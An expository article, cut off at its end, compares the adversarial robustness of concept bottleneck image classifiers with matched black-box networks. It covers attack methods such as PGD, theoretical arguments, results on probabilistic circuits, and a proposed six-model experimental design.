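# Concept bottlenecks and adversarial robustness: comparing interpretable models with black-box networks of the same shape

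## Concept bottleneck models and adversarial attacks

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores an input on attributes that people named in advance, such as wing colour or beak shape, and then picks a class from those scores alone. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input, chosen to make a classifier get it wrong. The practical question is whether basing a network's decision on named attributes makes it harder or easier to fool than an ordinary "black-box" network, whose inner values have no assigned meaning.

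Classifiers built on human-named attributes existed by 2009 for faces and animals, but networks that went straight from pixels to label soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple method that resizes one layer of any network to have one unit per concept and adds a training term that pushes each unit towards its concept. The paper's main aim was to let people correct the model. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite that value and see the diagnosis change. The paper covers robustness only in a short experiment near the end, but much of the later hope that these models would be robust rests on that experiment.

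### From pixels to a species

In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, software crops and resizes each photograph to 299 by 299 pixels, which gives 268,203 numbers across the three colour channels. Inception-v3, an image network pretrained on the large ImageNet collection, turns those numbers into 112 scores, one per bird attribute. A high score for "black wing" means that the network classifies the wing as black, and a sigmoid function can convert the score into a probability between 0 and 1. A single linear layer then combines the 112 scores into 200 species scores, and the highest one is the prediction. This layer receives no other information about the photograph, so two pictures with identical attribute scores get the same species prediction, however different they look.

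In symbols, the concept predictor g maps the input x to K concept scores, the head h maps those scores to a class, and the whole model is

f(x) = h(g(x)).

(Koh and colleagues write f for the head. Here h is always the head and f the whole model.)

The concept scores are real numbers rather than yes-or-no answers. Koh and colleagues connected the head of their jointly trained bird model to the raw scores; when they connected it to the probabilities instead, the species error rose from 0.199 to 0.224. An attacker may therefore be able to change the predicted species by shifting several scores at once, without flipping any attribute from present to absent.

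### Training regimes

Each training image xᵢ comes with a class label yᵢ and K concept labels cᵢⱼ. Joint training fits both parts together by minimising

Σᵢ [ L_Y(h(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ].

L_Y penalises a wrong class, L_C penalises a wrong concept, and λ sets the weight of the concept loss. For birds, Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01, the value that gave the best class accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. The concept loss still counts at this small weight because it is a sum of 112 terms. Setting λ = 0 removes the concept labels from training and gives the matched black-box network, which has the same layers but is trained only on classes. Koh and colleagues trained one as their control.

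Sequential training first fits g to the concept labels, then holds it fixed and trains h on g's outputs, so the class labels never influence the concept predictor. Independent training also fits g to the concept labels alone, but it trains h on the true concepts from the dataset, so h first receives g's predictions at test time.

A post-hoc CBM adds a concept layer and a new head to a trained network that has been frozen, so the concepts have no effect on the network's features. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this type of model in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, where each concept corresponds to a direction in the frozen network's feature space.

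### Attacks and budgets

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example. Suppose a model f correctly classifies an input x as y. A changed input x′ is adversarial if f(x′) ≠ y, x′ is still a valid image (every value between 0 and 1), and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

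The perturbation budget ε can only be interpreted if we know how distance is measured. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker shifts every one of the cuckoo image's 268,203 values by 0.001, the L∞ distance is 0.001 and the L2 distance is about 0.52. Shifting one value by 0.52 gives the same L2 distance but an L∞ distance 520 times larger. The scale of the pixel values also matters, since a budget of 8 on values from 0 to 255 is about 0.031 on values from 0 to 1. Some studies perturb the input of an image generator instead of pixels, so their ε is not comparable with any of these.

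A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access and has to query the model or build the attack on another network. Confusingly, "black-box network" refers to a network's lack of interpretability rather than the attacker's access, and most attacks on such networks in this literature are white-box attacks.

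The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. From a random point within the budget, it repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) ).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the classification loss. The attack moves every value by a step α in that direction. The projection Π then clips any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid range. This is the L∞ form; the L2 form follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. On a CBM, the gradient passes back through h and then g to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

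Even FGSM sharply reduces the accuracy of an undefended network. Mądry and colleagues trained a small network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and one FGSM step at ε = 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

A model's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under attack, so it depends on the attack as well as the model. Mądry and colleagues tested one defended network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a fixed perturbation budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate, because a better attack can only lower it. A model can look robust simply because its gradients don't lead the attack to effective perturbations, which is called gradient masking.

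PGD also depends on the choice of α. Croce and Hein removed that choice in APGD, which starts with a step of 2ε. At set intervals, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled at the current step size. After halving the step, it resumes from the best point found. A momentum term carries over part of the previous move. With the usual cross-entropy loss and the same number of iterations, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 defended models.

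Adversarial training is the main defence. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the images as they are; adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image that an attack can find within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and δ for the perturbation. In practice one runs PGD on each training batch and updates the weights on the result. It works, and it costs clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on unattacked images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Later variants with other losses and more data improved on the robustness of 2017, but the method is the same.

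### The datasets

Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph has 312 yes-or-no attributes, each labeled by a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, so the labels are inconsistent. One worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous. Koh and colleagues corrected for this by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, all crows are given that label. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.

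After the vote, every training photograph of a species has the same 112 concept labels, even where the wing is hidden or the bird is a female with different plumage. The labels therefore give no information about an individual picture beyond its species, but they do show which species resemble each other and in what respect. Zhang and colleagues use only 15 of the 112 concepts by default.

Concept MNIST adds concept labels to images of handwritten digits. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022), each image has twelve concepts, two for the shape of the digit and ten that encode which digit it is. Those ten only restate the class label, so results on this dataset are weak evidence about bottlenecks made of real attributes. *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* (Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues,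 2024) lists the shape concepts as curved and straight lines and adds others, including closed loops and intersection points.

RIVAL-10 is a coarse counterpart to CUB, with ten broad classes instead of 200 bird species. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) sorted about 26,000 ImageNet pictures into classes that match those of CIFAR-10 (bird, car, cat, ship and so on). Screened crowdworkers then labeled 18 attributes, such as wings, wheels, horns and "metallic", in each image and outlined where each attribute appears. A linear classifier given only the true attributes reaches 93.3% accuracy.

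### Birds on the wrong background

Intuitively, CBMs might be robust because a model that must first predict wing colour and beak shape ought to discard most of what is irrelevant to the species in a photograph. Koh and colleagues tested a version of this idea with a dataset they called TravelingBirds. They cut each CUB bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. Each species had its own kind of background in the training images, but they shuffled the assignment for the test images, so that a cuckoo that had always appeared on a forest path now appeared in a coffee shop.

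| Model | Species error, CUB | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, CUB | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched black-box network | 0.175 | 0.627 | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 0.199 | 0.482 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.243 | 0.496 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Independent CBM | 0.240 | 0.482 | 0.034 | 0.072 |

On ordinary CUB, the black-box network is the most accurate of the four. On shuffled backgrounds, it is the least accurate by 13 to 15 percentage points, far more than the variation between training runs. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the fact that species share concepts. Each species appears against one kind of background in training, so the background predicts the species well. It predicts a concept such as black wings poorly, because many species have black wings and they appear against many backgrounds. The control network had the same 112-unit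 layer, so the narrowness of that layer does not explain the gap, and the concept labels are the most likely cause.

The success was relative, since the CBMs still got about half of the birds wrong and their concept errors were roughly double those on ordinary CUB. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports the same error of 0.482 (51.8% accuracy) for its best CBM with a linear head on TravelingBirds.

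Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. A bottleneck filters out only the information that its concepts exclude. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) gives an example that supports their caution, in which the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the concept list included the background. When the researchers deleted the weights on the background concepts without retraining, the linear CBM became a trivial predictor, which suggests that it had been classifying the background. Bird-related concepts alone were enough to handle the shift.

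TravelingBirds shuffles backgrounds at random, without reference to any model, and gives all four models the same test, so it is not an adversarial attack. A white-box attacker computes a separate change for each image and each model. A new background replaces everything around the bird, which far exceeds any usual pixel budget, but it leaves the bird unchanged. An L∞ attack changes each value very little but may change all of them, including the pixels from which g computes the wing colour, so ignoring the background does not protect a model against it.

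Making a network more robust to small attacks can even make it less robust to background changes. Moayeri and colleagues added random noise to either the object or the background of RIVAL-10 images and compared the effects. ResNets (a common family of image networks) that had undergone adversarial training were more sensitive to the background, relative to the object, than normally trained ones. The parallel with TravelingBirds is loose, because random noise does not change the scene. Still, the result is reason enough not to infer resistance to small attacks from a test with new backgrounds.

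Whether CBMs are more robust than black-box networks has to be tested directly, by giving an attacker the same budget against a CBM and a matched black-box network and comparing their robust accuracy. Published results conflict. Rasheed and colleagues report that CBMs are more robust than convolutional networks with the same layers, while Zhang and colleagues find that which model is more robust depends on the kind of perturbation and the task.

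## Why a concept layer could raise or lower vulnerability

Before attacking any models, Rasheed and colleagues argued mathematically that CBMs should be more robust than standard networks, because a concept layer filters out image variation unrelated to the class. Work on narrow layers gives some reason to expect CBMs to be less robust. Neither argument settles the question, but the cases where they fail help show that the answer depends mainly on which features the concept labels lead a network to use.

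### The filtering argument

Rasheed and colleagues define the vulnerability of a network f at an input x as

V = ‖∇ₓ f(x)‖,

the size of the gradient of the output with respect to the input. If V is large, a small change in the right direction moves the output a lot. For a CBM, the chain rule turns this gradient into a product:

∇ₓ h(g(x)) = ∇ₓ g(x) · ∇_c h(c), where c = g(x).

The first factor is how much the concept scores, computed by g, change when the pixels change. The second is how much the class scores, computed by h, change when the concept scores change. Rasheed and colleagues argue that g reduces the first factor because it keeps only what is relevant to the class, and that h reduces the second because it works on a compressed input. They conclude that the product of the two factors must be smaller than the gradient of a network without a bottleneck.

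Writing a concept bottleneck model (CBM) as h(g(x)) doesn't show that it is more robust, because any layered network can be cut at any layer and written the same way. Rasheed and colleagues write their own standard network this way, with g and h of the same shape as in their CBM. The chain rule therefore gives both networks' derivatives the same form, a product of two factors. Which product is smaller depends on the weights found in training, which the argument doesn't address. The argument instead assumes that g discards irrelevant variation, which an experiment would have to establish.

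A narrow layer can also have a large gradient. For example, the single-unit layer g(x) = 1000·x₁ discards every input value except the first, yet its gradient has magnitude 1000. Discarding information prevents the output from changing in some input directions, but the output can still change very fast in the others.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved a version of this for whole networks with random weights. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.) With ℓ hidden layers, the gradient has a length of at least 1/2^(ℓ+1) with high probability, regardless of the layers' widths. A step along the gradient then flips the sign of the output, and its size relative to the input is of order 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. For the 268,203 values of a CUB image, 1/√d is about 0.002,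 though the theorem multiplies this by a constant that grows quickly with depth. The narrowest layer must be wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, so the result covers networks with real bottlenecks, but it gives no usable figure for a layer of 112 units. It also doesn't establish whether trained networks behave the same way.

V on its own is also a poor measure of vulnerability. If we multiply all of a network's class scores by 0.1, V falls tenfold, but the ranking of the classes doesn't change, so every adversarial example still works. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) makes the same point about the loss, noting that a smaller gradient does not make a network more robust if the gap the attacker has to close shrinks with it. A better first estimate is the margin, meaning the lead of the correct class over its nearest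 rival, divided by the size of the margin's gradient. For an L∞ attack, that size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, because the attacker can change every pixel value at once.

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) gives a lower bound on the pixel change an attacker needs to alter the concept scores. Changing the scores by a vector δ requires a pixel change of L2 size at least ‖δ‖₂/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of g, the function that maps pixels to concept scores. L is the largest factor by which g can magnify the distance between two inputs. The bound is useful as a robustness guarantee only if L is small, and training on concept labels does not make it small.

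### Compression and information

Rasheed and colleagues also support their case with information theory. They measure the information that the concepts filter out as

ΔI = H(Y | X, C) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the class Y that remains once the image X is known, and H(Y | X, C) is what remains once the concept scores C are known as well. But a CBM computes C from X. Anyone who has the image can work out the concept scores, so knowing them adds nothing, the two terms are equal and ΔI is always zero. The same holds for any layer of any deterministic network. Their other inequality, that C cannot hold more information about the class than X does, is true of every hidden layer too, including the 112-unit layer of a matched black-box network.

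These formulas are based on the information bottleneck principle, which is that a model should learn a compressed representation of the input that still predicts the target. Networks built on this principle have a training term that penalises the information they keep about the input. The usual CBM has no such term, only labels for some of the information it should keep. Several studies found networks with the penalty more robust, but *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) tested them again, found signs of gradient masking, and concluded that the earlier work had overestimated their robustness.

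### What a narrow layer rules out

Width does restrict a network in one precise sense. Suppose that the part of the network before the concept layer produces a vector of features z. A linear concept layer computes K scores c = Az, and a linear head computes C class scores Wc. Leaving out constant terms, the class scores are

WAz,

so the two layers act as a single matrix WA with one row per class. The rank of that matrix, the number of independent directions in which the class scores can vary, is at most K.

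If the number of concepts K is at least the number of classes C, as in RIVAL-10 with its 18 attributes and 10 classes, the concept layer doesn't restrict the class weights. For any matrix M of class weights, we can let the first C rows of A equal M and have W copy those C scores to the output. On CUB, the 200 species scores can vary in only 112 independent directions, so certain scores have to rise and fall together. Each species can still have a region where its score is highest. Even two directions are enough for this if we spread the 200 weight vectors around a circle.

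The restriction imposed by the concept layer still leaves the attacker many options, since one direction that moves the image across a class boundary is enough. The matched black-box network has the same layer, so the restriction matters only in a comparison with a network that lacks it.

The labels can restrict the model further. In a matched black-box network, training can produce any A. In a post-hoc CBM, the concepts fix A before the head is trained, so on RIVAL-10 the head can use only the 18 concept directions, even though there are more concepts than the 10 classes. If a useful direction in the feature space isn't a combination of those 18, the model loses it. Whether this loss improves robustness depends on how easily an attacker could have exploited that direction.

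With a sigmoid between the concept layer and the head, the two layers no longer collapse into one matrix. If K is at least C, the model can still approximate any linear function over a limited range by keeping its units near the middle of the sigmoid, where the curve is almost straight. If K is less than C, the class scores lie on a curved K-dimensional surface instead of a flat one. Because the sigmoid keeps each concept's probability between 0 and 1, one concept can shift the gap between two classes' scores by at most the difference between their weights for it. This limit protects the model if the weights are small, but nothing in the architecture keeps them small.

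The sigmoid can also make a model look more robust than it is. Its slope is 0.25 at a raw score of 0 and about 0.007 at a raw score of 5, so the gradient through a confident unit is nearly forty times weaker than through an undecided one. An attack that follows the gradient will concentrate on the undecided units. Yet if the perturbation budget is large enough to push a confident unit's raw score from 5 to −5, its probability drops from 0.993 to 0.007. The small gradient at the starting point does not reflect this possible drop, which is a common cause of gradient masking.

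Low rank may even make a network easier to fool. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies weight matrices in which a few directions dominate. A matrix stretches its input by some factor in each of several directions. If the squared factors sum to 1 and are spread evenly over 112 directions, each factor is about 0.09. If one direction has the whole total, its factor is 1, and a perturbation along it comes out more than ten times larger than it would from the even matrix. The paper's theorems give an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant that grows as the weights concentrate in fewer directions.

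The experiments matter more here, because an upper bound could rise without the network becoming weaker. Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one 400-unit hidden layer on MNIST, using a penalty that pushed its weight matrix towards low rank while holding the overall size of the weights fixed. As they strengthened the penalty, robust accuracy fell and the adversarial perturbations aligned more closely with the dominant directions. They found the same pattern in larger networks on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised robustness overall but did not remove the effect. In another test, they froze a network trained with a related penalty on CIFAR-100 and trained a new linear classifier on top for CIFAR-10. The weakness carried over, which is relevant to post-hoc CBMs.

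It would be a stretch to apply this directly to concept layers. Barsbey and colleagues compressed the weights of layers throughout the network, while a CBM narrows one layer, and 112 concept units may share the stretching quite evenly. They also cite studies in which sparse networks were more robust, and one in which moderate sparsity helped and extreme sparsity hurt. (A narrow layer may also force features to share units and interfere with each other, which is a separate mechanism.)

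### One shape, three outcomes

An invented example shows how models of identical shape can differ greatly in robustness. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input has 101 features. Given the class, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Each feature's mean is y times the matching entry of a vector μ, whose first entry is 1 and whose other hundred entries are 0.1. The first feature is therefore a strong clue to the class, and the other hundred are weak clues that together are as informative as the first.

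The model has a single concept unit, g(x) = w·x, and the head predicts the sign of that score. Under an L∞ attack with budget ε, the worst the attacker can do is to move every feature by ε against the sign of its weight. This shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The score is normally distributed around y(w·μ) with standard deviation ‖w‖₂, so the robust accuracy is exactly

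Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂ ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Against an L2 attack, the shift is ε‖w‖₂ instead.

| What the single unit learns | No attack | L∞ attack, ε = 0.2 | L2 attack, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only (w = μ) | 92% | 44% | 89% |
| A concept tied to the strong feature | 84% | 79% | 79% |
| A concept tied to the hundred weak features | 84% | 16% | 79% |
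| A mixture (weights 1 and 0.05) | 91% | 61% | 87% |

The first row is the black-box network. With enough data, training on class labels alone leads to w = μ, because that is the most accurate linear classifier for this problem. This classifier uses every feature, including a hundred weak ones that the attacker can easily reverse. A push of 0.2 moves the mean of each weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1, where it would be for the other class, but moves the mean of the strong feature only from 1 to 0.8.

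A concept label can therefore help or hurt. In both cases the model loses eight points of clean accuracy. If the label leads the unit to the strong feature, the model gains 35 points under the L∞ attack, but if it leads the unit to the weak features, the model becomes much easier to fool than the black-box network. We cannot distinguish the two concept models by clean accuracy, which is the same for both, or by the gradient V. Scaling each w to length 1 changes no prediction and gives every model in the table a Euclidean gradient of exactly 1.

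The fourth row roughly represents joint training, where the class loss pulls the unit away from its concept and back towards the weak features. Adding concepts can have a similar effect. With one concept for the strong feature and another for the sum of the weak features, a head that weights them 1 and 0.1 reproduces w = μ, and robust accuracy returns to 44%.

The ranking also depends on the attack. The black-box network is more accurate than the strong-feature concept model below an L∞ budget of about 0.06 and less accurate above it. Under an L2 attack, the black-box network is more accurate than both concept models at every budget, because an L2 attacker has to spread the budget thinly to push a hundred features at once. A correct comparison at one budget in one norm can therefore still be misleading.

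Concept labels do not specify which pixels a network should use. Because CUB's concept labels depend only on the species, any cue that identifies the species also predicts them. A concept predictor could learn "black wing" from the colour of the wing or from a faint texture found in photographs of black-winged species, and either would lower the concept loss. One has to attack the trained model to find out which cue it uses.

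### Neural probabilistic circuits

If everything depends on the concept predictor, a natural hope is to choose a head that at least doesn't make things worse. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, prove a result of this kind. A neural probabilistic circuit (NPC) is a type of CBM whose concepts are attributes with several possible values, such as the colour of a traffic sign. Its concept predictor outputs a probability for each value of each attribute. Its head is a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that stores the joint distribution of attributes and classes and can compute the probability of a class given any combination of attributes. The model goes through every combination a and adds up

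P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) · P(y | a).

The theorem measures change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions and runs from 0 to 1. For the worst perturbation within the budget, averaged over inputs, the class distribution changes no more than the joint distribution of the attributes, which changes no more than the sum of the worst changes in the individual attributes. The first bound holds because the change in P(y | x) is a sum of changes in P(a | x), each multiplied by P(y | a). For any fixed a, the values of P(y | a) add up to 1 over the classes, so the bound does not depend on the circuit.

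The theorem assumes that the attributes are independent of each other given the image, which lets the model multiply their probabilities. To analyze ordinary accuracy, Chen and Zhao also assume that the attributes contain everything the image reveals about the class, but the robustness bound does not need this second assumption.

Chen and Zhao's theorem shows that the circuit in an NPC cannot amplify a change in the attribute probabilities. A linear head followed by a softmax has no such guarantee, because large weights can turn a small change in the concepts into a large change in class probability. Chen and Zhao conclude that the robustness of an NPC depends only on its attribute recogniser, which is slightly stronger than an upper bound supports. The circuit also affects how much the output changes, since a circuit that gave the same class probabilities for every combination of attributes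 would be stable under any attack.

Even if a model does not amplify an attack, its prediction can still flip. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of an attribute from 0.55 to 0.45, and that attribute alone decides between two classes. The NPC's class probability also moves by only 0.10, but its prediction flips. A steep linear head might swing from 0.88 to 0.12 on the same input, which also flips its prediction. The theorem rules out a flip only if the top class leads by more than twice the distance the distribution can move. With many attributes, the summed bound soon becomes uninformative. If each of 112 attributes can move by 0.01, the bound is 1.12, but total variation distance can never exceed 1.

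Chen and Zhao then change how the model combines its two parts, in a version called RNPC. The idea resembles an error-correcting code. If any two classes differ in at least three attributes, a single wrong attribute still leaves the combination closer to the right class than to any other. A no-entry sign is red and round with a slash, so if an attack makes the model see blue, RNPC still counts "blue, round, slash" towards no-entry. The number of wrong attributes it can absorb is the radius

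r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋,

where d is the smallest number of attributes in which two classes differ.

The theoretical case that RNPC is more robust than NPC is incomplete. If the recogniser satisfies differential privacy, which here means that no perturbation within the budget can change its output probabilities by more than a fixed factor, then NPC's upper bound is larger than RNPC's by a factor of half the number of possible attribute combinations, or 50,000 for five digits. But a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller actual change. In the appendix, Chen and Zhao relate the two models' measures of attribute change directly and find that RNPC's is at most 1/c times NPC's, where c is a lower limit on the probability that the recogniser gives to the neighbourhood of any class. These neighbourhoods do not overlap, so with ten classes c is at most 0.1, and the result allows RNPC's measure to be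 ten times NPC's or more.

The experiments are more encouraging. Chen and Zhao built four datasets: rows of three or five handwritten digits whose sum the model has to predict (MNIST-Add3 and MNIST-Add5), synthetic faces with eight attributes, and a subset of German traffic signs. They compared NPC and RNPC with an ordinary CBM and another concept model, and all four models had a clean accuracy above 98% on every dataset. The main attack was L∞ PGD with 50 steps, aimed at one attribute at a time. On the digit datasets, its largest budget, 0.11, reduced the recogniser's accuracy on the attacked digit to nearly 0%. At that budget on MNIST-Add5, NPC's class accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. Under the largest L2 PGD attack on MNIST-Add5, NPC's fell below 60% and RNPC's stayed above 80%. On both digit datasets and the faces, NPC and RNPC were more accurate than the other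 two models at every PGD budget.

These results depend on redundancy that Chen and Zhao built into the data. MNIST-Add5 uses only ten of the 100,000 possible rows of five digits, chosen so that any two classes differ in all five positions, which gives a radius of 2. The original traffic-sign dataset has a radius of 0, and they had to select and merge classes to raise it to 1. RNPC's lead on the traffic signs still shrank as the attack budget grew, because an attack on one attribute also damaged the others. For example, diamond-shaped signs in that dataset are always white, so the recogniser may use shape to judge colour. Adversarial training of the recogniser reduced this spillover. RNPC's advantage also tended to shrink on the digit datasets once the attack targeted more attributes than the radius allows for.

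The attack is also weaker than it could be. It maximises the error on chosen attributes, whereas an attacker who wants a wrong class would follow the gradient of the class loss through the whole model and look for the set of attributes that takes the least perturbation to change. The reported accuracies are therefore upper estimates of accuracy under such an attack. One of the ablations on MNIST-Add5 shows why stability alone is a bad target. When Chen and Zhao set the radius to 5, every class's neighbourhood covered all combinations, so the output no longer depended on the image. Accuracy was 29.9% with and without the attack, and the model counted as perfectly robust under the paper's measure of prediction change.

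Even with stronger attacks, these experiments could not show whether concept layers in general raise or lower vulnerability, because all four models predict concepts and Chen and Zhao did not test a black-box network. NPC's lead over the ordinary CBM could come from its circuit, its separate small network for each attribute, or the independent training of its two parts. The CBM uses a single recognition network and joint training.

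## Building a comparison that separates architecture from training objective

A CBM usually differs from a black-box network in both architecture and training. It has a narrow layer that most black-box networks lack, and its training uses concept labels that the black-box network's training does not. If the two models differ in robustness, comparing only those two cannot show whether the layer or the labels are responsible. Separating the two effects requires more models and a clear definition of "the same shape."

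### What "same shape" can mean

In the loosest sense, two models have the same shape if they share a backbone. Zhang and colleagues give their standard classifier and their post-hoc CBM the same pretrained ResNet-50, which ends in 2,048 features. The standard classifier can use all of them, but the CBM's head receives only 15 concept scores on CUB. The models still differ in width, number of layers and the labels used to build them. Because the backbone is frozen, the comparison also cannot test whether training on concepts teaches a network to ignore irrelevant variation, as the filtering argument assumes.

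Matching the number of parameters controls very little, because adding a bottleneck barely changes the size of the network. A full-width network that maps 2,048 features to 200 species has 409,600 weights in its last layer. With a 112-unit concept layer in between, the network instead needs 2,048 × 112 weights into that layer and 112 × 200 out of it, for a total of 251,776. Inception-v3 has over 20 million weights, so the two networks differ in size by less than 1%. On RIVAL-10, with ten classes and 18 attributes, the network with the concept layer is the larger one. Equalising the counts on CUB would require a layer of 182 units, 70 of which would have no concept to predict.

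The strictest comparison uses a matched black-box network, which has all the CBM's layers, including the one with K units, and differs only in training. This isolates the effect of the concept labels well, but few people would put a 112-unit layer just before the output of an ordinary classifier. If the narrow layer itself lowers robustness, it does so in both networks, and the loss doesn't show up in the comparison.

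### Six models

These problems disappear if we train six models on the same backbone and compare them in pairs.

| Model | Path from features to class | Labels used in training | Clean accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Full-width network | All features to class | Classes | 82.7% |
| B. Matched black-box network | K units, then class | Classes | 82.5% |
| C. Joint CBM | K units, then class | Classes and concepts together | 80.1% |
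| D. Sequential CBM | K units, then class | Concepts for g, then classes for h | 75.7% |
| E. Side-output network | All features to class, with concepts as a second output | Classes and concepts together | 83.8% |
| F. Shuffled CBM | K units, then class | Classes and shuffled concepts together | – |

The accuracies are those of Koh and colleagues, who trained close equivalents of the first five but did not run adversarial attacks on them. For robustness, each contrast is the difference in robust accuracy between two models under the same attack:

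- B − A measures the effect of the shape, since neither network sees a concept label.
- C − B measures the effect of the concept loss, since the layers are identical.
- C − E measures the effect of forcing the decision through the concepts. Both models learn from the same labels, but the side-output network can ignore its concept scores when it picks a class.
- C − F measures the effect of what the concepts mean, since the shuffled CBM learns equally many labels with the same statistics but the wrong species attached.

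The contrast between the joint CBM and the side-output network needs a correction. Only the joint CBM has a narrow layer, so part of the difference could come from width alone. Subtracting the effect of shape gives

(C − E) − (B − A) = (C − B) − (E − A).

The right-hand side compares the effect of the concept loss in a network that must use the concepts with its effect in one that doesn't have to.

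The narrow layer lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 points, which is less than the uncertainty Koh and colleagues report for either network. The concept loss raises accuracy by 1.1 points when the concepts are a side output and lowers it by 2.4 points when the class depends on them. The labels therefore help a little, and making the class depend on the concepts lowers accuracy by 3.5 points. Someone who trained only the joint CBM and its matched black-box network would wrongly conclude that concept labels hurt accuracy. Robustness need not follow the same pattern, but the same mistake is possible there.

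The joint CBM lies between the matched black-box network, where λ is 0, and the sequential CBM, which Koh and colleagues describe as the limit as λ goes to infinity. Training the joint CBM at several values of λ is therefore worthwhile, because a single value might be unrepresentative. Published values of λ are comparable only if the papers combine the losses for individual concepts in the same way. A weight of 0.01 on a loss summed over 112 concepts is equivalent to a weight of 1.12 on a loss averaged over them.

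Someone deciding whether to replace an existing classifier with a CBM will care most about C − A, the combined effect of the shape and the concept loss. C − A alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Species codewords

The shuffled CBM is the least familiar of the six. It is useful because the majority vote on CUB's labels gives each species a fixed list of 112 yes-or-no values, which we can treat as its codeword. Eight values would be enough to tell 200 species apart, so these codewords are highly redundant. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) reports that a logistic regression trained on the true class-level concepts, without any images, reached 100% accuracy.

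The original labels, which describe individual photographs, contain much less information about the species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained several classifiers on those labels, and the best one identified the species in only 37.5% of test images. They also found that the two sets of labels agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs.

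A concept predictor that reported only what each photograph shows should therefore agree with the class-level labels about 82% of the time, but the joint CBM of Koh and colleagues agrees with them about 97% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can get so far above 82% only by using cues to the species to predict its typical attributes. The exact threshold is uncertain because some of the disagreement must come from mistakes in the labels. But when Saralajew and colleagues kept only the labels that the workers were most certain about, agreement rose by just two points, so hesitant guesses are not the main cause of the disagreement.

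In sequential training on CUB, the concept predictor never receives a class label, but it still learns to recognise species because the codeword identifies the class.

If a joint CBM proves more robust than its matched black-box network on CUB, there are two possible explanations. The concept labels may direct the network to wings and beaks, which are hard to disguise with a small perturbation. Or having 112 redundant targets for each species may help, whatever the targets mean. (Researchers have tried output codes on their own as a defence, though stronger attacks later broke a prominent example.) The shuffled CBM can help to tell these explanations apart because it keeps the codewords but removes their meaning.

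To build the comparison, we draw a random permutation π of the 200 species and give every training image of species y the codeword of species π(y), so a crow might get a hummingbird's codeword. This preserves the number of species each concept applies to, which concepts tend to occur together, and the set of distances between codewords. But the unit that used to represent "black wing" now represents an arbitrary group of species.

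If the joint CBM and the shuffled CBM are equally robust, and both are more robust than the matched black-box network, the gain comes from the codewords rather than their meaning. If only the joint CBM is more robust than the black-box network, meaning is the more likely explanation. Shuffling has two side effects that can make these results harder to interpret.

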